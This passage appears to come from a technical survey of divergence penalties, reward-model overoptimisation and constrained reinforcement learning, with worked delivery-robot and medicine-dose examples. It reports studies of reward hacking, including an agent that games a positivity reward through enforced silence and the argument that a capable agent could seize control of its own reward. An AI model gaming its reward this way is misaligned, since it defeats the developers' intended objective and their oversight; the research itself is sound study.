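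In five environments, the new method had better worst-case returns than ORPO, and a higher and less variable average reward over a wide range of correlations. The worst-case comparison somewhat favours the new method because it optimises that quantity. Liu and colleagues also have a version for true rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The worst-case reward is then a short list of weights, which a designer can use to see which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

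A broader objection applies to both methods. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) point out that keeping an agent near a safe reference creates a tension between preventing reward hacking and allowing legitimate improvement. The pandemic results above fit this description.

The alternative method screens the agent's experience. When a new observation conflicts with the reward the agent expected, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the observation and one without. It scores both by the agent's current estimate of return and discards the observation if the copy trained with it scores lower. In four grid tasks and three simulated-robot tasks with false sources of reward, this prevented reward hacking and did about as well as training on the true reward. On the robot tasks, a policy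 frozen after its initial training did much worse, which suggests that an agent forced to stay very close to its starting point would have missed much of the possible improvement.

The screening method needs no reference policy, but it still needs trusted behaviour because it starts from data that contain no hacking. For the grids, Opryshko and colleagues collected these data in versions where hacking was impossible. For their tomato task, they also had to supply a model of the environment without the illusion.

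### Replacing the reference

The delivery operator has a simpler problem because everyone now knows that the reference goes to the wrong place. The operator can delete the crossing from the reference and rescale the other shares to 0.857 for the corridor and 0.143 for the side street, or use the detour as the new reference.

| Route | Old reference | Crossing deleted | Detour as reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
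| Direct | 0.11 | infinite | infinite |
| Detour | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

Both replacements rule out the direct route, but neither does much to discourage the gamble, which returns two points more on average than the detour. With the crossing deleted, the robot chooses the gamble until the penalty weight exceeds about 10. With the detour as the reference, it chooses the gamble until the weight exceeds about 99, because it spends similar shares of its time in the same places on the gamble and the detour. The penalty could discourage bad trips only if the reference included information about them.

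Deleting entries is quick, but the resulting table may describe an impossible trip. If the side street is the only way around the crossing, there may be no way for a delivery to spend 86% of its time in the corridor. New trips that avoid the crossing are a better reference. They need to use the same states and actions as the old records, and the same dynamics as the policies under comparison.

The operator may also have a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable trips. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) uses both, by minimising

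$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\text{good}}) - (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\text{bad}}).$$

At $\lambda = 1/2$, the terms with the logarithm of the agent's own occupancy cancel, and the penalty becomes linear in that occupancy. The agent then in effect maximises an ordinary reward, the log of the ratio between how often good and bad trips visit a state-action pair. The penalty is convex for $\lambda > 1/2$ and concave for $\lambda < 1/2$. A concave penalty can leave the agent stuck on a poor policy, as can local volatility.

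As with a new map, existing policies can be scored against the new reference using only their stored occupancies. But an agent trained with ORPO has to train again, with a discriminator trained to recognise the new reference, because the old reference has already shaped its policy.

### Where the reference has no coverage

An infinite divergence suits a crossing that the operator has banned, but is less suitable for a street that the reference never used only because nobody had a delivery there. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues does not apply to a policy that enters such a street. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward could be where there is no coverage, so a worst-case calculation has to assume the worst about every new street.

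Infinite penalties also cause problems for algorithms, so designers usually make them finite. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving every entry of the reference a small minimum, such as $10^{-15}$, to keep the slope of the KL divergence bounded. A finite penalty then replaces the ban. If the crossing has a share of $10^{-15}$ in the second reference, the direct route's divergence is about 9.9. With the gamble closed, the robot still prefers the direct route to the detour whenever the penalty weight is below about 0.21. The chi-squared divergence would be about $9\times10^{13}$, which still amounts to a ban in practice, but such steep penalties make learning unstable. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the cap on their discriminator's penalty, numerical errors stopped the training.

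A reference learned by imitation has a similar problem that is harder to see. In three of the control tasks, the reference was a network trained to copy recorded behaviour. Such a network also assigns probabilities to actions in situations the records never covered, and these probabilities are guesses.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns that an optimiser can exploit unusual possibilities that an imitator is too uncertain to exclude. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action a high probability only if the trusted person it imitates would clearly have taken it, and which asks for help when it is too unsure. A penalty based on this imitator is at least as strict as one based on the trusted person. But the imitator's probabilities can sum to less than 1, and if they are all zero, every policy has infinite divergence, including one that acts exactly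 as the person would.

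## Divergence from a reference model in language models

A language model also starts as an imitator, trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote. It therefore gives some probability to nearly every possible reply, including ones that no sensible person would write. When developers then train the model with rewards, they often use the original imitator as the reference and penalise divergence from it.

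The model is the policy, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. An episode is one reply to a prompt.

### Training from human feedback

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. Developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on examples of good replies. The result is the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
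2. People compare pairs of replies. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a higher score $r(x,y)$.
3. Reinforcement learning, often with PPO, raises the scores of the policy's replies while a penalty keeps the policy near the reference.

The last step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

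where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The divergence is between distributions of whole replies. It equals the sum of the next-token divergences along a reply, averaged over the replies the policy writes. A limit on this sum is stricter than one on the average per step, as in the earlier example of the irreversible action.

Algorithms use the tokens they sample to estimate the divergence. *iGRPO* (2026), a training method for mathematical reasoning, computes $\rho - \ln\rho - 1$ for each token, where $\rho$ is the reference's probability for that token divided by the policy's. This quantity is never negative, and its average is the KL divergence because $\rho$ averages 1.

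### The optimum and a forbidden reply

For a single prompt, one can treat the probabilities $\pi(y)$ as free numbers that add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the best ones with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\Big) + \mu = 0,$$

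so $\ln\pi(y)$ is $\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. The optimum is therefore

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

Solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the divergence depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this optimum as a Bayesian update, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

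Suppose someone asks how much of a medicine to take, and the model has three possible replies. It can refer the person to a pharmacist (reward 0), give general advice (reward 1) or state an exact dose (reward 3).

| Policy | Referral | General advice | Exact dose | Mean reward | KL from the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
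| $\beta = 1$ | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |

At $\beta = 1$, for instance, the three probabilities are proportional to $0.70$, $0.25e$ and $0.05e^3$.

Now suppose the developer forbids exact doses after training. A larger $\beta$ moves the policy back towards the reference, but an exact dose has the highest reward, so its share stays above the reference's 5% at every positive $\beta$. The developer therefore has to change the reward or the reference to enforce the new rule. At $\beta = 1$, lowering the reward for an exact dose from 3 to −6 reduces its share to about one reply in 11,000. Deleting exact doses from the reference and rescaling the remaining probabilities reduces their share to 0 at every $\beta$. Deletion is harder with a real model because a dose can be worded in many ways, so the developer would have to fine-tune the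 reference again or filter its output.

The formula also limits how far rewards can move the policy from the reference. A reply with probability 0 under the reference keeps probability 0. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a paper on image generators, notes that if every reward is 0 or 1, no output becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference.

### Overoptimisation of the reward model

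As in the control tasks, the penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from errors in a proxy reward, here the reward model's score.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage from optimising too hard against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. They used both PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

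The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d) \;\text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad R = d\,(a - b\ln d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-$n$ the peak is at $d = a/2b$. The researchers chose that formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

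Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

At a given divergence, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but not higher gold scores. The penalty only stopped the policy from drifting further, which the researchers compare to ending training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. They also can't use their gold model to detect a second kind of error, in which human raters prefer replies that only look good.

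For the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the difference in reward between two replies is $\beta$ times the difference in $\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Direct preference methods use this relation to train the policy on comparisons without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

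*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the penalty on newer models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge at penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. When scored by a stronger judge, the model showed similar reward hacking at every weight. This agrees with the 2022 result, although the tests covered only one policy and one judge.

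If the penalty works mainly by limiting the distance, a developer needs to know how much distance the reward model can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the number of comparisons $M$. They model each reply's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a KL budget of $K$, the expected gain is at most

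$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ replies, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws grows only as the square root of $\ln N$. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. With $p = 1$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 24%.

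The researchers tested this form with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Like Gao's experiments, these used a model in place of people.

### When the reward has extreme errors

Gao's curves are measurements on particular reward models. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a KL penalty can work at all. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.) They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. Whether the penalty can work depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-kt}$ with $k > 0$.

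If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, a policy can have both an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Suppose, for example, that the error in the proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the reference. One reply in $10^{12}$ then has an error above a million, and the average error among these replies is two million. A policy that writes one of them every 100,000 replies, and otherwise acts like the reference, raises the mean proxy reward by about 20 with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. Getting the same increase from errors above 10,000 would take about 0.01 nats, so more extreme errors give the same increase with less divergence. True utility hardly changes if it has a light tail, because the policy behaves as before in all but one reply in 100,000.

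If the probability of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same increase by the same method would require a divergence of about 20 nats, however extreme the errors. In the formula for the optimum, $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$ when the reward is heavy-tailed, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

Kwa and colleagues point out that the KL divergence between occupancies has the same weakness. The chi-squared divergence is less vulnerable. In the example it is about 100 whether the threshold is 10,000 or one million, but for tails heavier than $1/t^2$ it would also shrink as the threshold rose.

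The optimal policy's true utility does grow without limit as $\beta$ falls to 0 if the error and true utility are independent, both have light tails, and true utility has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and errors that average zero are not enough. In one of the paper's examples, true utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error is 0 except when true utility is between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores come mostly from mediocre replies with large errors, so selecting harder for the proxy never raises true utility much above 1.

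Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that scored unusually high under the larger model. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its replies would have a divergence of 13.35 nats but would raise mean reward by less than 0.03, a gain far too small to justify that much divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

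If errors were light-tailed and independent of utility, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed would not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happened because errors and utility are not independent, so replies with large errors tend to be worse. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

The existence of a bad policy also doesn't mean that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training process, and that a bounded reward prevents the problem. Rewards of 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones are therefore safe in this respect. But bounding the reward doesn't suit every task. For example, a trading agent whose penalty for losses is capped would have no reason to prefer a loss at the cap to a much larger one.

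### When the reference is an imitation

The reference only imitates people, which remains a problem even when the reward is bounded. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show why a close imitation may not be close enough. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

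The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the person's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that agrees with it until some new event happens and then switches to maximising the agent's reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer. Both hypotheses fit the data equally well, because the event has never happened. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the second hypothesis gets at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. A policy that makes the switch then has a total divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats over all later steps.

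More training data helps very little. As data accumulates, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The argument matters for safety only if near-maximum reward is dangerous. The researchers expect it to be dangerous for a capable agent that could, for example, take control of its own reward.

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral served as both the student and the reference model. The agent's reward was the positivity of each student reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed penalty per token caused trouble. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. The researchers therefore built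 a policy network that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and receives a reward of 0.5, so mutual silence reliably produced reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent also shifted toward silence, but less completely. GPT-3.5, another language model, rated the original Mixtral teacher better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

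A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to a one-in-22,000 event. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent like this, so the agent was probably further from real people than from Mixtral. Making the conversation longer with the same total budget did not weaken the effect. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

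The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern and then stay in it with little further divergence from the imitator. The theorem also assumes that the policies with the highest reward are usually simple, which the experiment does not show, as the researchers acknowledge. The theorem is about an idealised imitator that no computer can run. Their proposed remedy, a pessimistic imitator that asks for help, has the same difficulty, since nobody knows how to approximate it efficiently.

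They also looked for a better measure than KL and found that total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, is worse. Under a limit on that distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the reference is the trusted person's true policy. A limit on KL at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference.

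### Changing β without retraining

Finding a good $\beta$ usually means training a model for each candidate value. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using the formula for the optimum twice. The ratio $\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so raising it to a power $\lambda$ gives $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$. The optimum for the weight $\beta/\lambda$ is therefore

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

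The formula no longer contains the reward. In the medicine example, combining the reference and the $\beta = 1$ policy with $\lambda = 2$ gives exactly the $\beta = 0.5$ policy. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the reference.

A language model can't calculate this for every possible reply, so the method, decoding-time realignment, applies the formula to one token at a time. Each model produces a list of numbers called logits, one per possible token, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. With $h_{\text{ref}}$ and $h_\beta$ for the two models' logits, the next token comes from

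$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda h_\beta + (1-\lambda)h_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The token-by-token method is only an approximation. Suppose that a reference starts half its replies with "Yes" and half with "No", and that half the "No" replies continue with a good explanation. If training makes that explanation four times as likely relative to the other replies, the share of replies containing it rises from 0.25 to 0.57. With $\lambda = 2$, the exact share is 0.84, but the token-by-token method gives 0.81. The method gives "No" too low a probability as a first token because it doesn't account for the improvement in the continuation.

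Liu and colleagues tested the approximation on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model at $\beta = 0.1$, used the method to approximate training at weights from 0.2 down to 0.01, and also retrained at those weights. An automatic judge gave the realigned and retrained models similar scores, and both sets of results suggested that a weight of 0.1 kept the model too close to the reference. When the models instead ranked pairs of human-labelled summaries, the gap in accuracy between the realigned and retrained models grew as $\lambda$ increased above 1.

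The method suggested that raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 would make the chat model Zephyr-7b only slightly worse at conversation. The researchers retrained the model to check.

| Zephyr-7b | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | School mathematics (GSM8K, %) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | not given | 36.47 |
| Retrained at $\beta = 0.2$ | 7.23 | 30.02 |
| Original, $\beta = 0.1$ | 7.37 | 12.74 |

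The stronger penalty preserved most of the reference model's mathematical ability but slightly reduced conversational performance. These scores are for retrained models, so they show that the method can find a good setting but don't show that the method's own output is equally good.

Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each reply. Averaging the two models' parameters takes less of both but worked less well. Large values of $\lambda$ also damage the text. A chat model asked how to make a fake credit card gave instructions at $\lambda = 0$, a clear refusal at $\lambda = 1$ and a garbled refusal at $\lambda = 10$.

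In the medicine example, no positive $\lambda$ enforces the ban on exact doses, for the same reason that no positive $\beta$ does. A negative $\lambda$ would reduce their share below 5%, but it reverses every reward, so it would also make general advice rarer. The same algebra can combine several models trained on different rewards, so a developer with a model trained to avoid exact doses could add it at this stage. Chehade and colleagues also combine two frozen 7B models, but to apply a new risk.

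### Which training methods keep the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models had KL penalties towards a predictive base model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as part of RLHF with PPO, where it is most useful because the reward is learned. Research papers from 2025 and 2026 show more variety, especially in training for reasoning, where a program can often check the answer and the reward has fewer errors to exploit.

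Many of these reasoning methods build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several replies to each prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average, so it needs no separate network to predict rewards. Its original objective includes a KL penalty. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps that form and gives the usual reasons, that the penalty stabilises updates and prevents excessive drift from the reference. *iGRPO* also keeps a penalty.

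*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets $\beta = 0$, citing evidence from the same year that models can perform better without the penalty. The 2026 experiments with language-model judges also omitted the penalty by default. Methods without the penalty usually keep GRPO's clipping, which limits how much the policy gains from changing a token's probability in a single update, but many small updates can still take the policy far from where it started.

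*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty in a model that handles both images and text. On visual mathematics problems, the model without the penalty learned faster and did better at most stages of training. On general benchmarks, the model with the penalty did better throughout. The paper attributes the difference to the model without the penalty forgetting what it knew. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the risk to the objective, which no longer involves the base model when $\beta = 0$.

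Some papers use a divergence penalty to limit the size of each update. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term on tasks that gave only a rare reward at the end. That term penalised divergence from the recent policy that had generated the training data, so the result is evidence for keeping updates small, not for staying near a trusted model.

For school mathematics, the same paper used a weight of 0.001. With rewards of 0 and 1, the limit $e^{1/\beta}$ is $e^{1000}$. At the exact optimum, a correct answer that the base model gives once in a billion attempts would become almost certain. GRPO rescales rewards, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that such a small weight mainly slows the drift during a run of limited length.

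Another option is to replace the reference with the current policy at intervals during RLHF, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does. If each stage reached its optimum, the stage after each reset would multiply the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so two stages at $\beta = 1$ would give the same policy as one stage at $\beta = 0.5$. In practice, resets did better than keeping the old reference and lowering $\beta$ on a matching schedule. The paper attributes this to the new reference keeping the policy near the good region it has just found.

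These choices affect how a developer can enforce a new rule, such as a ban on exact doses. Without a KL penalty, replacing the reference doesn't change the training objective, so the developer has to impose the ban through the reward or a filter. With resets, if the first reference gives exact doses zero probability, every later one does too. If it gives them a small probability and the reward still favours them, each reset makes them more common.

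## Policies trained in advance for a range of safety limits

A developer who bans something after training has to correct a policy that learned under other rules. Designers who expect the rules to change can prepare the policy during training. In the simplest case, where a cost limit may change, they train one policy for many limits and the operator chooses one at deployment, much as the owner of Choi's robot chooses a level of caution.

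Suppose the gamble is unavailable and every step at the crossing costs the delivery robot 1, so a direct trip costs 3 and a detour costs nothing. If the operator allows an average cost of $b$ per trip, where $b$ is at most 3, the robot's best policy is to take the direct route on a share $b/3$ of its trips, for a mean return of $8 + 2b/3$. A policy that receives $b$ as an input can learn this rule for every limit. A policy trained only for $b = 2$ would still take the direct route on two trips out of three after the operator lowered the limit to 1.

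### The limit as an input

Constraint-conditioned policy optimisation, a 2023 method, gives a neural network the safety limit along with the state. The network trains at a selection of limits and learns to estimate rewards and costs at the limits in between, so the operator can choose a limit that was not used in training.

The constrained decision transformer, also from 2023, learns from recorded episodes. It is a transformer, the type of sequence-processing network used in most language models. As Moeini, Kwon and colleagues explain in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the network receives the episode so far, along with the total reward and total cost still to come. Both totals are known for a recorded episode, so the network can learn which actions led to which totals. At deployment, the operator supplies the totals they want.

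The operator may ask for an impossible combination of return and cost, such as an average return of 10 and an average cost of 0 for a delivery robot. In a larger task, it is hard to tell in advance which combinations are possible.

Sauté RL, from 2022, instead adds the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at $z_0 = b$, and after a step with cost $c_t$ it becomes

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

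Dividing by $\gamma$ keeps the budget in the same units as the discounted costs still to come. A large penalty replaces the reward whenever the budget is negative, and any standard algorithm can train the policy on this modified reward. If the penalty is infinite and some policy can always stay within the budget, the best policy never exceeds it, though a trained network only approximates that policy.

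This limit applies to every episode, so it is stricter than a limit on the average. With a budget of 2 per trip, the delivery robot can never take the direct route, so its return is 8, compared with 9.33 under an average limit of 2.

The operator can lower the limit at deployment by starting the robot with a smaller budget $z_0$. A robot that has used 20 of its 25 units is in the same state as one that started with 5, so training at one budget teaches it something about smaller ones. But a robot that starts with 25 and rarely uses more than 5 gets almost no practice with a nearly empty budget. Drawing the starting budget at random during training avoids this.

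### Learning a new map with a fixed network

The methods above assume the costs stay in the same places, but Moeini and colleagues let the map change as well. They use in-context reinforcement learning, in which the network's parameters stay fixed after training but its input grows to include the agent's earlier episodes. If the agent hit an obstacle in its first episode on a new map, the network can use that record to avoid the obstacle in the second.

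The limit applies to each episode separately. For $K$ episodes on one map, with returns $G_k$ and total costs $C_k$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K G_k\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le \delta \;\text{ for every } k.$$

Training repeats these steps:

1. The algorithm draws a map and a budget at random.
2. The agent plays 50 episodes on that map in a grid task, or 20 in the simulated-robot tasks. At every step it receives the history so far and the remaining budget. The budget falls with each cost and returns to its full value when a new episode starts.
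3. The algorithm updates the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$ by the Lagrangian approach, with two changes. It penalises predicted cost only in episodes that went over the budget, and it changes $\lambda$ in proportion to the costliest episode's cost minus the budget.

(The published pseudocode compares every episode with a single $\delta$ and uses the random budget only as an input. An agent trained exactly like that would have no reason to respond to the input, so $\delta$ presumably stands for the budget drawn in the first step.)

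The penalty is $\lambda\sum_k \max(0,\, \mathbb{E}[C_k]-\delta)$, which counts only the amounts by which episodes' expected costs exceed the limit $\delta$. Suppose the limit is 5 and two episodes have expected costs of 9 and 1. With one ordinary multiplier for both, the first episode's excess of 4 and the second's shortfall of 4 would cancel. With this penalty, the total is $4\lambda$. This matters because an agent is likely to hit most obstacles in its first few episodes on a new map, and low costs later do not undo that damage.

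The theorem of Moeini and colleagues describes a point where neither the policy nor the multiplier $\lambda$ changes any further. It assumes that expected rewards and costs are bounded and vary continuously with the policy, that a best policy within the limits exists, and that the constrained problem has the same optimal value as its Lagrangian version. The policy at such a point keeps each episode's expected cost within the limit and earns as much reward as any policy that does. No episode's expected cost can exceed the limit, because $\lambda$ would then rise. The penalty is therefore 0, and any policy within the limits that earned more would also have a higher penalised score. Conversely, every best policy, paired with a suitable $\lambda$, is such a point.

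The researchers do not prove that training converges to such a point and leave this to future work. The theorem also covers only the training task, so the agent's ability to stay within the limit on a new map has been shown in experiments but is not guaranteed.

### Searching in the dark

The SafeDarkRoom task uses a nine-by-nine grid with 25 obstacles and one goal. The agent starts in the centre and observes only its own position. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. Two other tasks use the Point and Car robots from Safety-Gymnasium, with the sensors for obstacles and goals switched off.

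The goal and obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edge in the tests. Moeini and colleagues prove that the two distributions of positions separate completely as a parameter $\alpha$ grows without limit, but their experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$, where the distributions still overlap considerably. Under the paper's formula, 28% of training positions and 77% of test positions lie more than 3.4 squares from the centre. The agent had therefore seen obstacles near the edge during training, though seldom so many at once.

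The main baseline, safe algorithm distillation, is a network trained to imitate recordings of PPO with a multiplier as that algorithm learns. Like the constrained decision transformer, it receives the desired reward and cost as inputs, but its history also contains the reward and cost of each step.

On 16 test maps, the new method's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all three tasks. The baseline did so only in the grid task, and more slowly. The new agent also got more reward when given a larger budget, while the baseline's reward and cost varied haphazardly. The researchers report these results only in plots, so it is hard to tell how closely the agent kept to each budget.

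The comparison is somewhat unfair to the baseline, which had few examples of an agent using a large budget well. A later version of the paper, which calls the method SCARED, reports that the recordings for the grid came from runs with cost limits of 0, 2.5 and 5, while the tests used budgets of up to 10. For the Point and Car robots, the recorded limit was always 0 and the tests used budgets of up to 50. The recordings include high-cost episodes, but these come from early in training, when the agent was unskilled. The researchers suspect that the baseline's data were insufficient. However, the baseline used about 4 million steps of experience on the grid, compared with about 1 million for SCARED.

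The later version also adds two running robots whose target speed changes from one history to the next, and two baselines that update their parameters during the test.

The first version's tests used the same range of budgets as its training, 1 to 15 on the grid and 10 to 50 for the robots. On the grid, many of these budgets hardly restrict an agent that knows the way to the goal, because the goal is at most eight moves from the centre and the cost of a direct trip can't exceed 8. Budgets above 8 matter only while the agent is still searching for the goal.

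The agent's memory is also limited to 1,500 steps, which is 50 episodes of 30 steps or 20 episodes of 75. The network did poorly with short histories and improved with longer ones. A robot in service for months would have to drop or condense its old experience, and might then forget where the obstacles are.

### Updating the policy inside a certified region

Training a policy further on a new task changes its parameters and can make it lose safe behavior it learned on an old one. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calculates how far each parameter can move before this could happen.

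The designer first labels every action that has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. In a state with $m$ safe actions, the policy passes a test if it gives those actions a total probability above $m/(m+1)$. The most probable safe action must then have a probability above $1/(m+1)$, and the unsafe actions together have less than that, so an agent that always takes its most probable action takes a safe one. For example, if a state has three safe moves and one that leads into a hole, the safe moves need a total probability above 0.75. The test can fail a safe policy, such as one that gives 0.25 to the only safe action and 0.1875 to each of four unsafe ones.

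The algorithm then searches for the largest box around the old parameters in which every policy passes this test. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each parameter with an interval and calculates the resulting range of the network's outputs. PPO can then train the policy on the new task. After every update, the algorithm moves any parameter that has left the box back to its edge.

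On the old task, the policy is guaranteed never to choose an action labelled unsafe, at any point during the new training and from any starting state. The guarantee requires a finite number of states and actions, correct labels, at least one safe action in every state, an old policy that passes the test, and an agent that always takes its most probable action. It doesn't ensure that the policy is safe on the new task, or that the box contains a policy that can do the new task.

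Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The holes moved between the old task and the new one. One baseline trained without restrictions, and another used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task but sets no hard limit. The table gives average results after training on the new task. A reward of 1 means the agent reached the goal.

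| Lake and method | Safe trips, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4, unrestricted | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4×4, EWC | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 4×4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 8×8, unrestricted | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8×8, EWC | 12% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8×8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

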